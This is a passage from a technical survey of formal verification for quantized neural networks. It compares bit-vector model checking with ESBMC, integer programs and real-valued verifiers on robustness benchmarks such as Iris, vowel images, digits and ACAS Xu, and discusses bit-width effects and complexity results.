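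The resolution of the lookup tables had a large effect:

| Step of the table | Entries | Iris: safe / counterexample / unfinished | Vocalic: safe / counterexample / unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 72 / 9 / 0 | 21 / 54 / 0 |
| 0.01 | 1,201 | 72 / 9 / 0 | 22 / 53 / 0 |
| 0.001 | 12,001 | 70 / 0 / 11 | 20 / 0 / 55 |

One verdict changed from unsafe to safe between the two coarser tables. With the finest table, ESBMC still proved 90 of the 94 safe properties but found none of the 62 counterexamples. Frama-C's bounds may explain the difference, since they make proofs easier but did not speed up the search for counterexamples. Sena and colleagues used steps of 0.01 in the remaining experiments, although they mention three decimal places when discussing limitations.

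### Verdicts from 6 to 32 bits

The researchers then checked every property at every width from 6 to 32 bits for Iris and from 7 to 32 bits for Vocalic. At the smallest width, each network has no fractional bits. Ten of the 27 Iris properties and seven of the 25 Vocalic properties were safe at some widths and unsafe at others. The table shows eight of these 17 properties, where P means ESBMC proved the property, C means it found a counterexample, and ? means the run did not finish. The percentages and numbers in the first column give the size of the input region.

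| Property | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris setosa, 40% | P | P | C | P | P | P | P | P | P | P |
| Iris setosa, 50% | P | P | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | P |
| Iris versicolor, 40% | P | C | P | C | C | C | P | P | P | P |
| Iris virginica, 40% | P | C | P | P | C | P | P | P | P | P |
| Vowel A, 20 | | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | C | C |
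| Vowel A, 40 | | P | C | P | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Vowel I, 20 | | C | P | C | ? | C | C | C | C | C |
| Vowel U, 20 | | P | P | C | P | C | P | P | P | P |

Sena and colleagues point out that these regions are close to the largest size for which the network is robust, so a small change in the arithmetic can change the verdict. The verdicts are almost constant from 12 bits upward for Iris and from 14 bits upward for Vocalic. A proof of robustness at 16 bits is therefore weak evidence that the same network is robust at 8 bits.

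Some of the irregular verdicts may come from overflow instead of rounding. In discussing their counterexamples, Sena and colleagues give B = 8 with F = 4 and B = 32 with F = 16 as example formats, although their overflow analysis requires six or seven integer bits. With B = 8 and F = 4, the largest value is 7.9375, but neurons in the two networks can reach 23.3 and 53.9. If the series switched to these formats at 8 and 32 bits, this would explain why the verdicts for four properties change at 8 bits and change back at 9. It could also explain why the setosa property was unsafe at every width from 8 to 31 bits but safe at 32. With a fixed number of integer bits, going from 31 to 32 bits would refine the step only from 2^−25 to 2^−26, which is very unlikely to change a verdict.

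At 6 bits, ESBMC declared all 27 Iris properties safe. This format has no fractional bits, so an input between 0 and 1 can only become 0 or 1. Many different flowers therefore have the same stored measurements, and a network this coarse can easily be robust. Sena and colleagues do not report its accuracy. Contradictory assumptions would also make ESBMC declare all 27 properties safe, and a run with `assert(0)` would show whether the assumptions are contradictory.

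Running times rose with the width up to about 15 bits and increased little from 16 bits on. Some individual properties took almost the same time at every width, others fluctuated, and a few became gradually slower.

The lookup tables probably contribute to the weak link at larger widths. With steps of 0.01 between −6 and 6, a hidden neuron can output at most about 1,200 different values, however many bits its format has. At seven fractional bits, the fixed-point step is 1/128, or about 0.008, which is finer than the table's. Additional bits change the sums, but the next activation function removes most of their effect. This could also help explain why the verdicts settle at 12 to 14 bits. Networks with ReLU have no such table, so neither result necessarily applies to them.

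The counterexamples also change with the bit width. At 8 bits, the altered vowel images differ from the originals in a few large, visible steps of grey. At 32 bits, the changes are small and spread over the whole image, as in typical attacks on floating-point networks.

### Forty-five collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers compressed a large table of manoeuvres into 45 neural networks, which have become a standard benchmark for verifiers. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLU neurons. (Song and colleagues write 300 per layer.)

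Sena and colleagues checked one property, property 1, on all 45 networks. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They compared ESBMC with two real-valued verifiers, Marabou and Neurify. Marabou extends an SMT-style search with special rules for ReLU, while Neurify propagates symbolic intervals and splits neurons when the bounds are too loose.

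| Tool | Arithmetic | Networks verified |
|---|---|---|
| ESBMC with Frama-C intervals | fixed-point, B = 32, F = 4 | 45 |
| Neurify | real-valued | 45 |
| Marabou | real-valued | 32, with 13 timeouts |

ESBMC was considerably faster than Marabou. Neurify was faster than ESBMC on most networks when Neurify used up to 22 processors in parallel. When Neurify ran on one thread, ESBMC was faster on 24 of the 45 networks.

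The result shows that the C-level method can handle a 300-neuron network, but it is weak evidence that exact integer verification is as fast as real-valued verification. Sena and colleagues chose property 1 because it caused the fewest timeouts in the other tools. The property holds for all 45 networks, so the experiment doesn't test how well ESBMC finds counterexamples in networks of this size. Both competing tools date from 2021 or earlier, and real-valued verifiers have since become much faster.

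The fixed-point format matters even more. Sena and colleagues needed 28 of the 32 bits for the integer part to rule out overflow. The remaining four bits give steps of 1/16, so rounding to nearest would turn every weight smaller than 1/32 in absolute value into zero. The researchers do not report whether the networks still give sensible advice at this precision.

So few fractional bits can also make the input space small. If the inputs were scaled to between 0 and 1 before rounding, as Sena and colleagues describe for their method, each would have only 17 possible values, and five inputs would have 17^5, or about 1.4 million, combinations. Property 1 restricts three of the inputs further. Each network has about 13,000 weights, so a program could run it on every combination within minutes. However, the example bounds that Song and colleagues give for QNNVerifier are in the original units,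 with distances of up to 60,760. If the experiment used those units, there were many more possible inputs.

Sena and colleagues did not directly compare their method with earlier ones for quantized networks because, they write, none came with reliable code for reproducing the experiments. They also note that their two classifiers are small and were trained on small datasets, which probably made the classifiers less robust and counterexamples easier to find.

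### Searching for the smallest safe widths

*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) combines a genetic algorithm with ESBMC to search for the coarsest safe quantization. The genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, proposes a bit width for each layer and tries to keep the total small. ESBMC then checks whether the quantized network still predicts the original class for every input in given regions. If it finds a counterexample, the genetic algorithm must propose widths that also preserve the original class for that input, and ESBMC checks again.

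Each candidate must be checked separately because robustness can appear and disappear as the number of bits grows. A binary search could miss the smallest safe width or mistake another width for it. The method either returns a verified set of widths or fails at the largest width the user allows.

Matos and colleagues tested it on five ACAS Xu networks and on small classifiers for digits, irises and wheat seeds. They report up to 72 percent better accuracy than an existing quantization technique. They define a quantized layer as one with rounded weights and biases but unrounded inputs and sums, so the proofs do not cover rescaling, saturation or accumulator overflow. A network from this search would need another check before it runs in integer arithmetic.

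*QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) corrects a quantized network that has lost accuracy. The method compares the quantized network with the original on a set of tests to find the neurons responsible for the errors. It then uses a mixed-integer linear program to compute new weights that fix the failed tests without breaking the others. The method works on large image classifiers such as MobileNetV2 and ResNet, which are far larger than the networks ESBMC can verify. But the linear program covers only the chosen tests, so the repair carries no guarantee for other inputs.

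### ESBMC's record on network code

The C-level approach depends on the model checker giving correct answers. To test this, *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) collects 32 neural networks in plain C with 607 properties. Existing software verifiers struggled to give correct verdicts, partly because they did not fully support C's mathematical functions.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, extended the collection to 912 tasks with known answers and tested eight verifiers on it. Each task had a limit of 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. The 2024 version of ESBMC solved 162 tasks and gave no wrong answers:

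| Kind of task | Tasks | Solved by ESBMC |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 inputs | 86 | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 25 |
| Networks built for the benchmark | 380 | 38 |
| Networks from a neural-network verification competition | 331 | 0 |

CBMC, another model checker, solved 371 tasks but reported 121 violations that do not exist. Manino and colleagues develop ESBMC, but they ran the competition version unchanged.

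ESBMC solved 62 percent of the tasks on single components and about 5 percent of those on whole networks. Most of the solved networks were the smallest of their kind. All the tasks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which produce larger circuits than integers of a few bits, and the limits were much tighter than in the 2021 experiments. These results therefore don't show how ESBMC would perform on 8-bit networks, but they give no reason to expect it to handle large ones.

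ESBMC's results on the same tasks have varied between versions. An older version gave 295 wrong answers because of a bug in its implementation of k-induction, a technique for proving properties of loops without unrolling them completely. Nobody noticed the bug until the first edition of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 version gave none of these wrong answers. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved only 114 but gave no wrong answers.

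QNNVerifier offers k-induction as an option, but the command that Sena and colleagues print does not select it, so this error may not have affected their results. The command also turns off ESBMC's array-bounds checks, so ESBMC would not report a table lookup with an invalid index. Given this history, anyone who relies on a proof from ESBMC has reason to record the version and repeat important proofs with a second tool.

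ESBMC reaches its limits even sooner with graph neural networks, because the input is an unknown graph and every added vertex brings more variables, sums and activation functions. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* reports times for two small networks. ESBMC took 33 seconds to check a simple three-layer test network on all of the roughly 69 billion graphs with six vertices. For a trained one-layer network with only two values per vertex, it took 17 seconds with one vertex and an hour and a half with two. Adding the second vertex made the check more than 300 times slower, although it raised the number of possible graphs only from 2 to 16.

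## Verdicts and scale compared with real-valued verifiers

Bit-exact verification is slow, and tools for real-valued networks are much faster, so an engineer could verify the original network before quantization and rely on that result for the device. Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often such results did not hold after quantization for their digit classifier.

### Two verdicts on each of 244 digits

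They ran Reluplex, an early complete verifier for ReLU networks, on the real-valued classifier and compared its verdicts with their own bit-exact ones. The comparison covers the 244 of 300 test images for which every run finished. Newer tools are much faster than Reluplex, but any complete real-valued verifier would give the same verdicts, apart from floating-point errors.

The two verdicts can differ in either direction. In a missed attack, the real-valued network is robust but the quantized one has a counterexample. In a false alarm, only the real-valued network has one. Even when both networks are attackable, the attack that Reluplex finds may fail on the quantized network. The counts below follow from the percentages that Giacobbe and colleagues print:

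| B | Both robust | Missed attacks | False alarms | Both attackable | Of these, Reluplex's attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 (25.0%) | 8 (3.3%) | 13 | 1 |
| 7 | 207 | 16 (6.6%) | 4 (1.6%) | 17 | 1 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 (2.9%) | 1 (0.4%) | 20 | 2 |
| 9 | 222 | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 222 | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 20 | 4 |

Reluplex proved 223 images robust. At 6 bits, 61 of these proofs were wrong for the quantized network. At 10 bits, one was.

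The figure for 6 bits looks worse than it is. At that width the network misclassifies 65 of the 244 images without any change to the pixels, and the study appears to count these images as attackable. The next table separates them out. It also shows how many attacks a gradient search designed for quantized networks failed to find:

| B | Classified correctly | Robust | Correct but attackable | Attacks missed by gradient search |
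|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 179 | 170 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 224 | 211 | 13 | 4 |
| 8 | 225 | 217 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 230 | 223 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 233 | 223 | 10 | 0 |
| Real-valued | 231 | 223 | 8 | 0 |

At 6 bits, only nine images are both classified correctly and attackable, so at least 52 of the 61 missed attacks must be misclassifications that an engineer would notice by running the quantized network on the unchanged images. By the same reasoning, at least three of the 16 missed attacks at 7 bits are misclassifications, and up to 13 would need a proper search.

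The same correction raises the miss rate of gradient search. Giacobbe and colleagues write that it missed about 10 percent of the attackable images at 7 bits. But a misclassified image needs no search, so the four misses are better compared with the 13 images in the fourth column, of which they are almost a third. A likely reason for the misses is that rounding turns the network into a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the search has to take its direction from a smoother substitute.

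Failed attacks became more common as the bit width grew, from one in 13 to four in 20. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that attacks have to be targeted more precisely at higher bit widths. With so few cases, the increase could also be due to chance.

False attacks are easier to catch than missed ones. An engineer can run any reported attack on the quantized network and discard it if it fails, although this doesn't prove that no other attack exists. When the real-valued verifier misses an attack, it reports success, so the engineer has nothing to test. The sample may also understate how common these errors are, because the 56 excluded images probably include many close to a decision boundary, where solvers take longest and rounding most easily changes the verdict.

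Accuracy is a poor guide to the bit width needed for robustness. The classifier gets more than 90 percent of the 244 images right with 7 or more bits, but it is robust on more than 90 percent only with 9 or more.

### Why more bits need not help

The disagreements tend to become rarer with more bits, but not always. Giacobbe and colleagues give 5/16, or 0.3125, as an example. Rounded to nearest, with ties upward, it becomes 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. The errors are 3/16, 1/16 and 1/16, so the third bit moves the rounded value from below 5/16 to above it without reducing the error. A requirement that the value be at least 0.3 holds over the reals and with one or three fractional bits, but fails with two.

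An extra fractional bit never increases the error when a single number is rounded to nearest, because the finer grid contains the coarser one. It can, however, increase the error in a sum of rounded numbers. For example, the exact sum of 0.3 and 0.8 is 1.1. Rounding both to whole numbers gives 0 + 1 = 1, an error of 0.1, while rounding them to one fractional bit gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, an error of 0.4.

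Giacobbe and colleagues turned this effect into a small network whose robustness comes and goes. Its second output simply repeats the input. Its first output ignores the input and computes a constant in four steps, starting from 0.5. After each multiplication the network drops the bits that do not fit:

| F | 1.5 × 0.5 | 1 minus the result | Times 1.5 | Times 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
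| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3 |
| Real numbers | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3 |

For the input 1.5, the first output is larger in every row. If an attacker can change the input by up to 1, the second output can reach 2.5, which exceeds the first output only when F = 2. The network is therefore robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two. For the input 4.5 and changes of up to 2, the network is robust only with two fractional bits. The second output starts out larger and can fall to 2.5, which still exceeds the first output when F = 2 but not when F is 1 or 3. The attacks that work in those two cases also differ, since the input 3.5 changes the class when F = 1 but not when F = 3.

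### How large a network each method can handle

Real-valued verifiers compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the 2026 problems and ranks 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al.), it also won every year from 2021 to 2025.

The table compares the competition's problems with the largest networks from the bit-vector experiments. For the competition, the last column gives the average time limit, computed from each benchmark's total budget. The organizers considered benchmark networks of these sizes a reasonable challenge, but it is possible that no tool solved every problem.

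| Network | Size | Arithmetic | Allowed change | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, plain formula (2020) | 52,650 parameters | 6 to 10 bits | 1 or 2 grey levels | median 18 minutes to 9 hours |
| Convolutional digit classifier (2020) | 2,238 neurons | 6 bits | not stated | median 3 h 39 min |
| Digit classifier, simplified formula (2021) | 52,650 parameters | 6 bits | 1 to 4 grey levels | median 5 s, 73 of 391 unsolved |
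| ACAS Xu, bit-vectors (2022) | about 13,000 parameters | 8 bits | ranges for five inputs | median 98 s, 5 of 180 unsolved |
| ACAS Xu, competition | about 13,000 parameters | real | ranges for five inputs | limit about 2 min |
| CORA image classifiers, competition | 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters | real | varies | limit 30 s |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers, competition | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | real | varies | limit about 100 s |
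| Tiny ImageNet classifier, competition | 3.6 million parameters | real | varies | limit about 100 s |
| VGGNet-16, competition | 138 million parameters | real | varies | limit 20 min |

The CIFAR-100 networks have about 50 to 70 times as many parameters as the digit classifier, and VGGNet-16 has about 2,600 times as many. The comparison favors the real-valued verifiers because the bit-vector results are four to six years old and used one processor core per query, while α,β-CROWN ran on a cloud machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card. Even so, hardware and age are unlikely to account for differences of this size.

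The gap is smaller in the ACAS Xu rows, which is consistent with ESBMC's speed on these networks being comparable to that of the real-valued tools of 2021. These networks have 300 hidden neurons and only five inputs, so they don't contain the long sums that slow down a bit-vector solver.

None of the network types in the competition's benchmark overview uses multi-bit integers. The closest are traffic-sign classifiers whose activation function returns only the sign of its input, as in a binarized network.

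### What linear bounds can do

α,β-CROWN never builds a circuit. For every neuron it computes a straight line below the activation function and another above it, then combines these lines into a bound on the output. Take a ReLU whose input t lies between −15 and 26, and suppose the next layer computes ReLU(t) − 0.5·t. Interval analysis ignores the connection between the two terms, so it can only guarantee a result of at least 0 − 13 = −13.

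A linear bound keeps this connection. For any slope α from 0 to 1, ReLU(t) is at least α·t. With α = 0.5, the result is at least 0.5·t − 0.5·t = 0, which is its true minimum. The α in the tool's name refers to these slopes, which the tool adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the bound on the output.

If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits a neuron into the cases t ≥ 0 and t < 0. ReLU is linear in each case, so the relaxation of that neuron becomes exact. The β refers to a way of including these case conditions in the same bound calculation. Additional inequalities called cutting planes tighten the bounds further, and *Clip-and-Verify* uses linear constraints to shrink the region left to check. Most of the computation is matrix operations, which a graphics card can run for many cases at once.

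These techniques don't apply to a bit-blasted formula, because it no longer contains inequalities. A SAT solver can still choose a ReLU case by branching on the sign bit of t, but this simplifies the problem less. Fixing the sign of every neuron in a real-valued network makes the network linear, and a linear program then settles the remaining question quickly. In a quantized network, every neuron still rounds, so an integer problem remains even after the solver has chosen which case of each clip applies.

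Henzinger and colleagues describe the same obstacle in terms of the activation function. With F = 4 fractional bits and a cap of 7, the real-valued ReLU-7 has three straight pieces. The quantized version has 113 flat steps, one for each output from 0 to 112, and the number of steps roughly doubles with each additional fractional bit.

Linear bounds can still handle rounding, since rounding a number v down gives a result greater than v − 1 and at most v. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, already handles the floor function as an activation function. The linear bounds add an uncertainty of up to one step per neuron, so a complete method would still need an exact procedure for the cases they leave undecided.

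Some of the gap may also come from differences in how much work has gone into each kind of tool. This could change quickly, since two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

### Floating-point errors in real-valued tools

Real-valued verifiers can also make rounding errors, because they compute their bounds in floating point. In 32-bit floating point, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. If a tool rounds a bound in the wrong direction, it may report a proof that does not hold. Henzinger and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who in 2020 exploited such errors to construct attacks on networks that a verifier had reported as robust. Reluplex failed and reported numerical instability when Giacobbe and colleagues tried it on their convolutional classifier.

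Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, since one tool could prove a property while another found a "counterexample" just outside the permitted region, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the judges no longer use it to penalize a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts in such borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

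Tools also differ in what they guarantee. PyRAT's developers say its results are sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. NNV and n2v can fall back on a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox relies on sampling to report some properties as proved, a method its developer describes as unsound. Integer formulas avoid floating-point errors.

### What the hardness results mean

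Henzinger and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation for the difference in scale. Verifying a real-valued ReLU network against linear conditions is NP-complete. They proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, even with no restriction on the inputs. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much harder problems. The proof assumes that the problem states bit widths in binary and that the output condition may apply logical operations to all bits of a vector at once.

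The proof uses very wide vectors as truth tables. For example, to encode the statement "for every p there is a q that differs from p", where p and q are true or false, one part of the network outputs the constant vector 01, which lists the two possible values of p. Another part lets the solver choose a two-bit vector for q. The output condition requires the two vectors to differ in every position, and q = 10 satisfies it. With k "for every" variables, the vectors need 2^k bits, but writing down that width takes only k + 1 binary digits. Thirty such variables require vectors of more than a billion bits, so the theorem has little bearing on 8-bit networks.

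Alsmann and colleagues worked out in 2026 which assumption causes the hardness. They remark that researchers have often misread the earlier theorem, which proves a lower bound only and depends on the richer language for conditions. Their results distinguish a network whose weights are already integers of a fixed width from a network with exact weights and a separately stated format:

| What the problem states | Linear conditions | Bitwise conditions |
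|---|---|---|
| Network with exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights and a fixed-point format, its width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The middle row describes the networks in this report. Membership in NP follows because a counterexample is a short certificate that can be checked just by running the network. Floating-point formats give the same results as the bottom row if the exponent has a fixed width. If the width is not fixed, the exact complexity with bitwise conditions is still open.

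Quantization therefore does not put the usual verification problem in a harder complexity class, and the 2021 theorem doesn't explain why bit-vector methods handle only small networks. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead compared with real-valued ones. Their conclusion concerns worst cases in broad classes, and two NP-complete problems can differ enormously in how long typical instances take.

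### Integer programs against bit-vectors

Other methods respect integer arithmetic without using bit-vectors. Mistry and colleagues compared their mixed-integer linear program with the bit-vector translation of Baranowski and colleagues, using Boolector as the solver. The networks are small classifiers and controllers, all with B = 8 and F = 4. TwinStream is a set of artificial networks whose output is positive by construction, and Collision Avoidance predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Each cell gives the median time for solved queries and the number left unsolved:

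| Benchmark | Queries | Limit | Integer program, 1 thread | Integer program, 8 threads | Bit-vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers of 16 | 100 | 1 min | 7.9 s, 0 | 4.6 s, 0 | all unsolved |
| Digits, ten layers of 10 | 100 | 1 h | 319 s, 14 | 51 s, 0 | all unsolved |
| Digits, two layers of 256 | 100 | 1 h | 261 s, 8 | 107 s, 0 | all unsolved |
| Collision Avoidance | 500 | 1 h | 2.8 s, 0 | 1.6 s, 0 | 22.8 s, 0 |
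| TwinStream | 81 | 2 h | 1.7 s, 15 | 1.3 s, 15 | 12.4 s, 17 |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 1 h | 3.4 s, 40 | 4.2 s, 20 | 98 s, 5 |

Mistry and colleagues put the advantage at an order of magnitude in most cases. On Collision Avoidance, the solver takes a fraction of a second, and most of the remaining time is spent generating the constraints. The difference is larger on the digit networks because the bit-vector version solved none of the queries. The widest digit network has about five times as many weights as the classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues.

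ACAS Xu is the exception. The integer program was faster when it finished, but it left 20 or 40 queries unsolved, compared with five for bit-vectors. Mistry and colleagues suspect that the solver gets stuck in unpromising parts of the search space. Running eight threads with slightly different settings halved the failures, which supports this explanation.

They also compared their method with the simplified bit-vector formulas of Henzinger and colleagues and report speedups of 15 times on digits and 8.5 times on clothing. These figures need some care because the bit-vector times match those Henzinger and colleagues had published from a different machine, and because the speedups compare means. The medians are close, at 5.4 seconds for the integer program and 5 for bit-vectors on digits, and 5.5 and 4 on clothing. The integer program's advantage comes from the hard queries, where the bit-vector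 times vary far more.

Mistry and colleagues also overstate the number of unsolved queries. They attribute 288 timeouts to the bit-vector method by subtracting the 512 images it solved from 800, but Henzinger and colleagues posed only 655 queries, so the true number is 143. The integer program still did better, since it solved all 800.

The method's running time hardly changes with the bit width because the solver stores every value as a 64-bit floating-point number. Mistry and colleagues tested this with formats of up to 16 bits, although at that width the solver's tolerance can make a rounded result one step too low. The method also does not support wrap-around, which has no simple counterpart in a linear program, or smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

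Zhang and colleagues reported that QVIP, which also uses an integer program, was two orders of magnitude faster than solving the simplified bit-vector formulas. Debbas and colleagues describe QVIP and a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 as sound and complete, but computationally demanding and hard to scale.

### Counting violations and bounding the error

A solver that answers "satisfiable" has found one counterexample, but its answer doesn't show how many there are. *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks* (Downing, Eiers and colleagues) presents VerQ2, a tool that counts counterexamples. It follows every possible path through the network. At each hidden neuron the path splits into three, depending on whether the output is 0, the largest representable value or something in between. Linear inequalities over integers describe each path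 exactly, including rounding to nearest, and the tool counts the inputs that satisfy them and are misclassified.

Downing and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from voice measurements. In one region of 1,089 inputs, the first network misclassifies 12 and the second 273, so an ordinary verifier would reject both. Averaged over 11 regions, however, the second network is more robust, classifying 95.4 percent of inputs correctly compared with 90.4 percent for the first.

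Downing and colleagues tested 16 networks of this kind, with at most three hidden layers and 70 hidden neurons, at B = 8 and F = 4. VerQ2 found the exact count in 119 of 160 tests, in about a minute on average, although the regions contain billions of inputs. Running the network on every input would have taken about a day per test. In the other 41 tests, VerQ2 ran out of time and returned the violations it had found, which give a correct upper limit on the share of robust inputs. The tests compared VerQ2 with sampling and exhaustive testing, but not with bit-vector tools. The method can count exactly, but only for small networks, because the number of paths can triple with every neuron.

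A different approach is to bound how far the quantized network's outputs can differ from the real-valued network's, which can let a proof about the real-valued network carry over to the quantized one. Suppose a real-valued verifier proves that the correct class always leads by at least 0.8, and quantization changes each output by at most 0.3. The lead can then shrink by at most 0.6, so the quantized network is robust too.

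Debbas and colleagues compute these error bounds with zonotopes. In 150 experiments on ACAS Xu networks, they compared a plain version and a version with additional linear constraints with the symbolic mode of QEBVerif, an earlier tool for the same task:

| Method | Average time | Width of the bounds, radius 3/256 | Width, radius 26/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zonotopes | 0.002 s | 2.3 | 1,108 |
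| Zonotopes with constraints | 0.38 s | 1.4 | 706 |
| QEBVerif, symbolic mode | 0.56 s | 8.5 | 435 |

All three methods are far faster than any exact method, and their bounds are sound, but they are incomplete. If the bound is larger than the lead, the result for the quantized network is inconclusive. None of the three produces counterexamples. Constrained zonotopes give the tightest bounds for small regions and QEBVerif for larger ones, but at the largest radius even the best bounds are hundreds of units wide. QEBVerif can tighten its bounds with an integer program, but this takes considerably longer.
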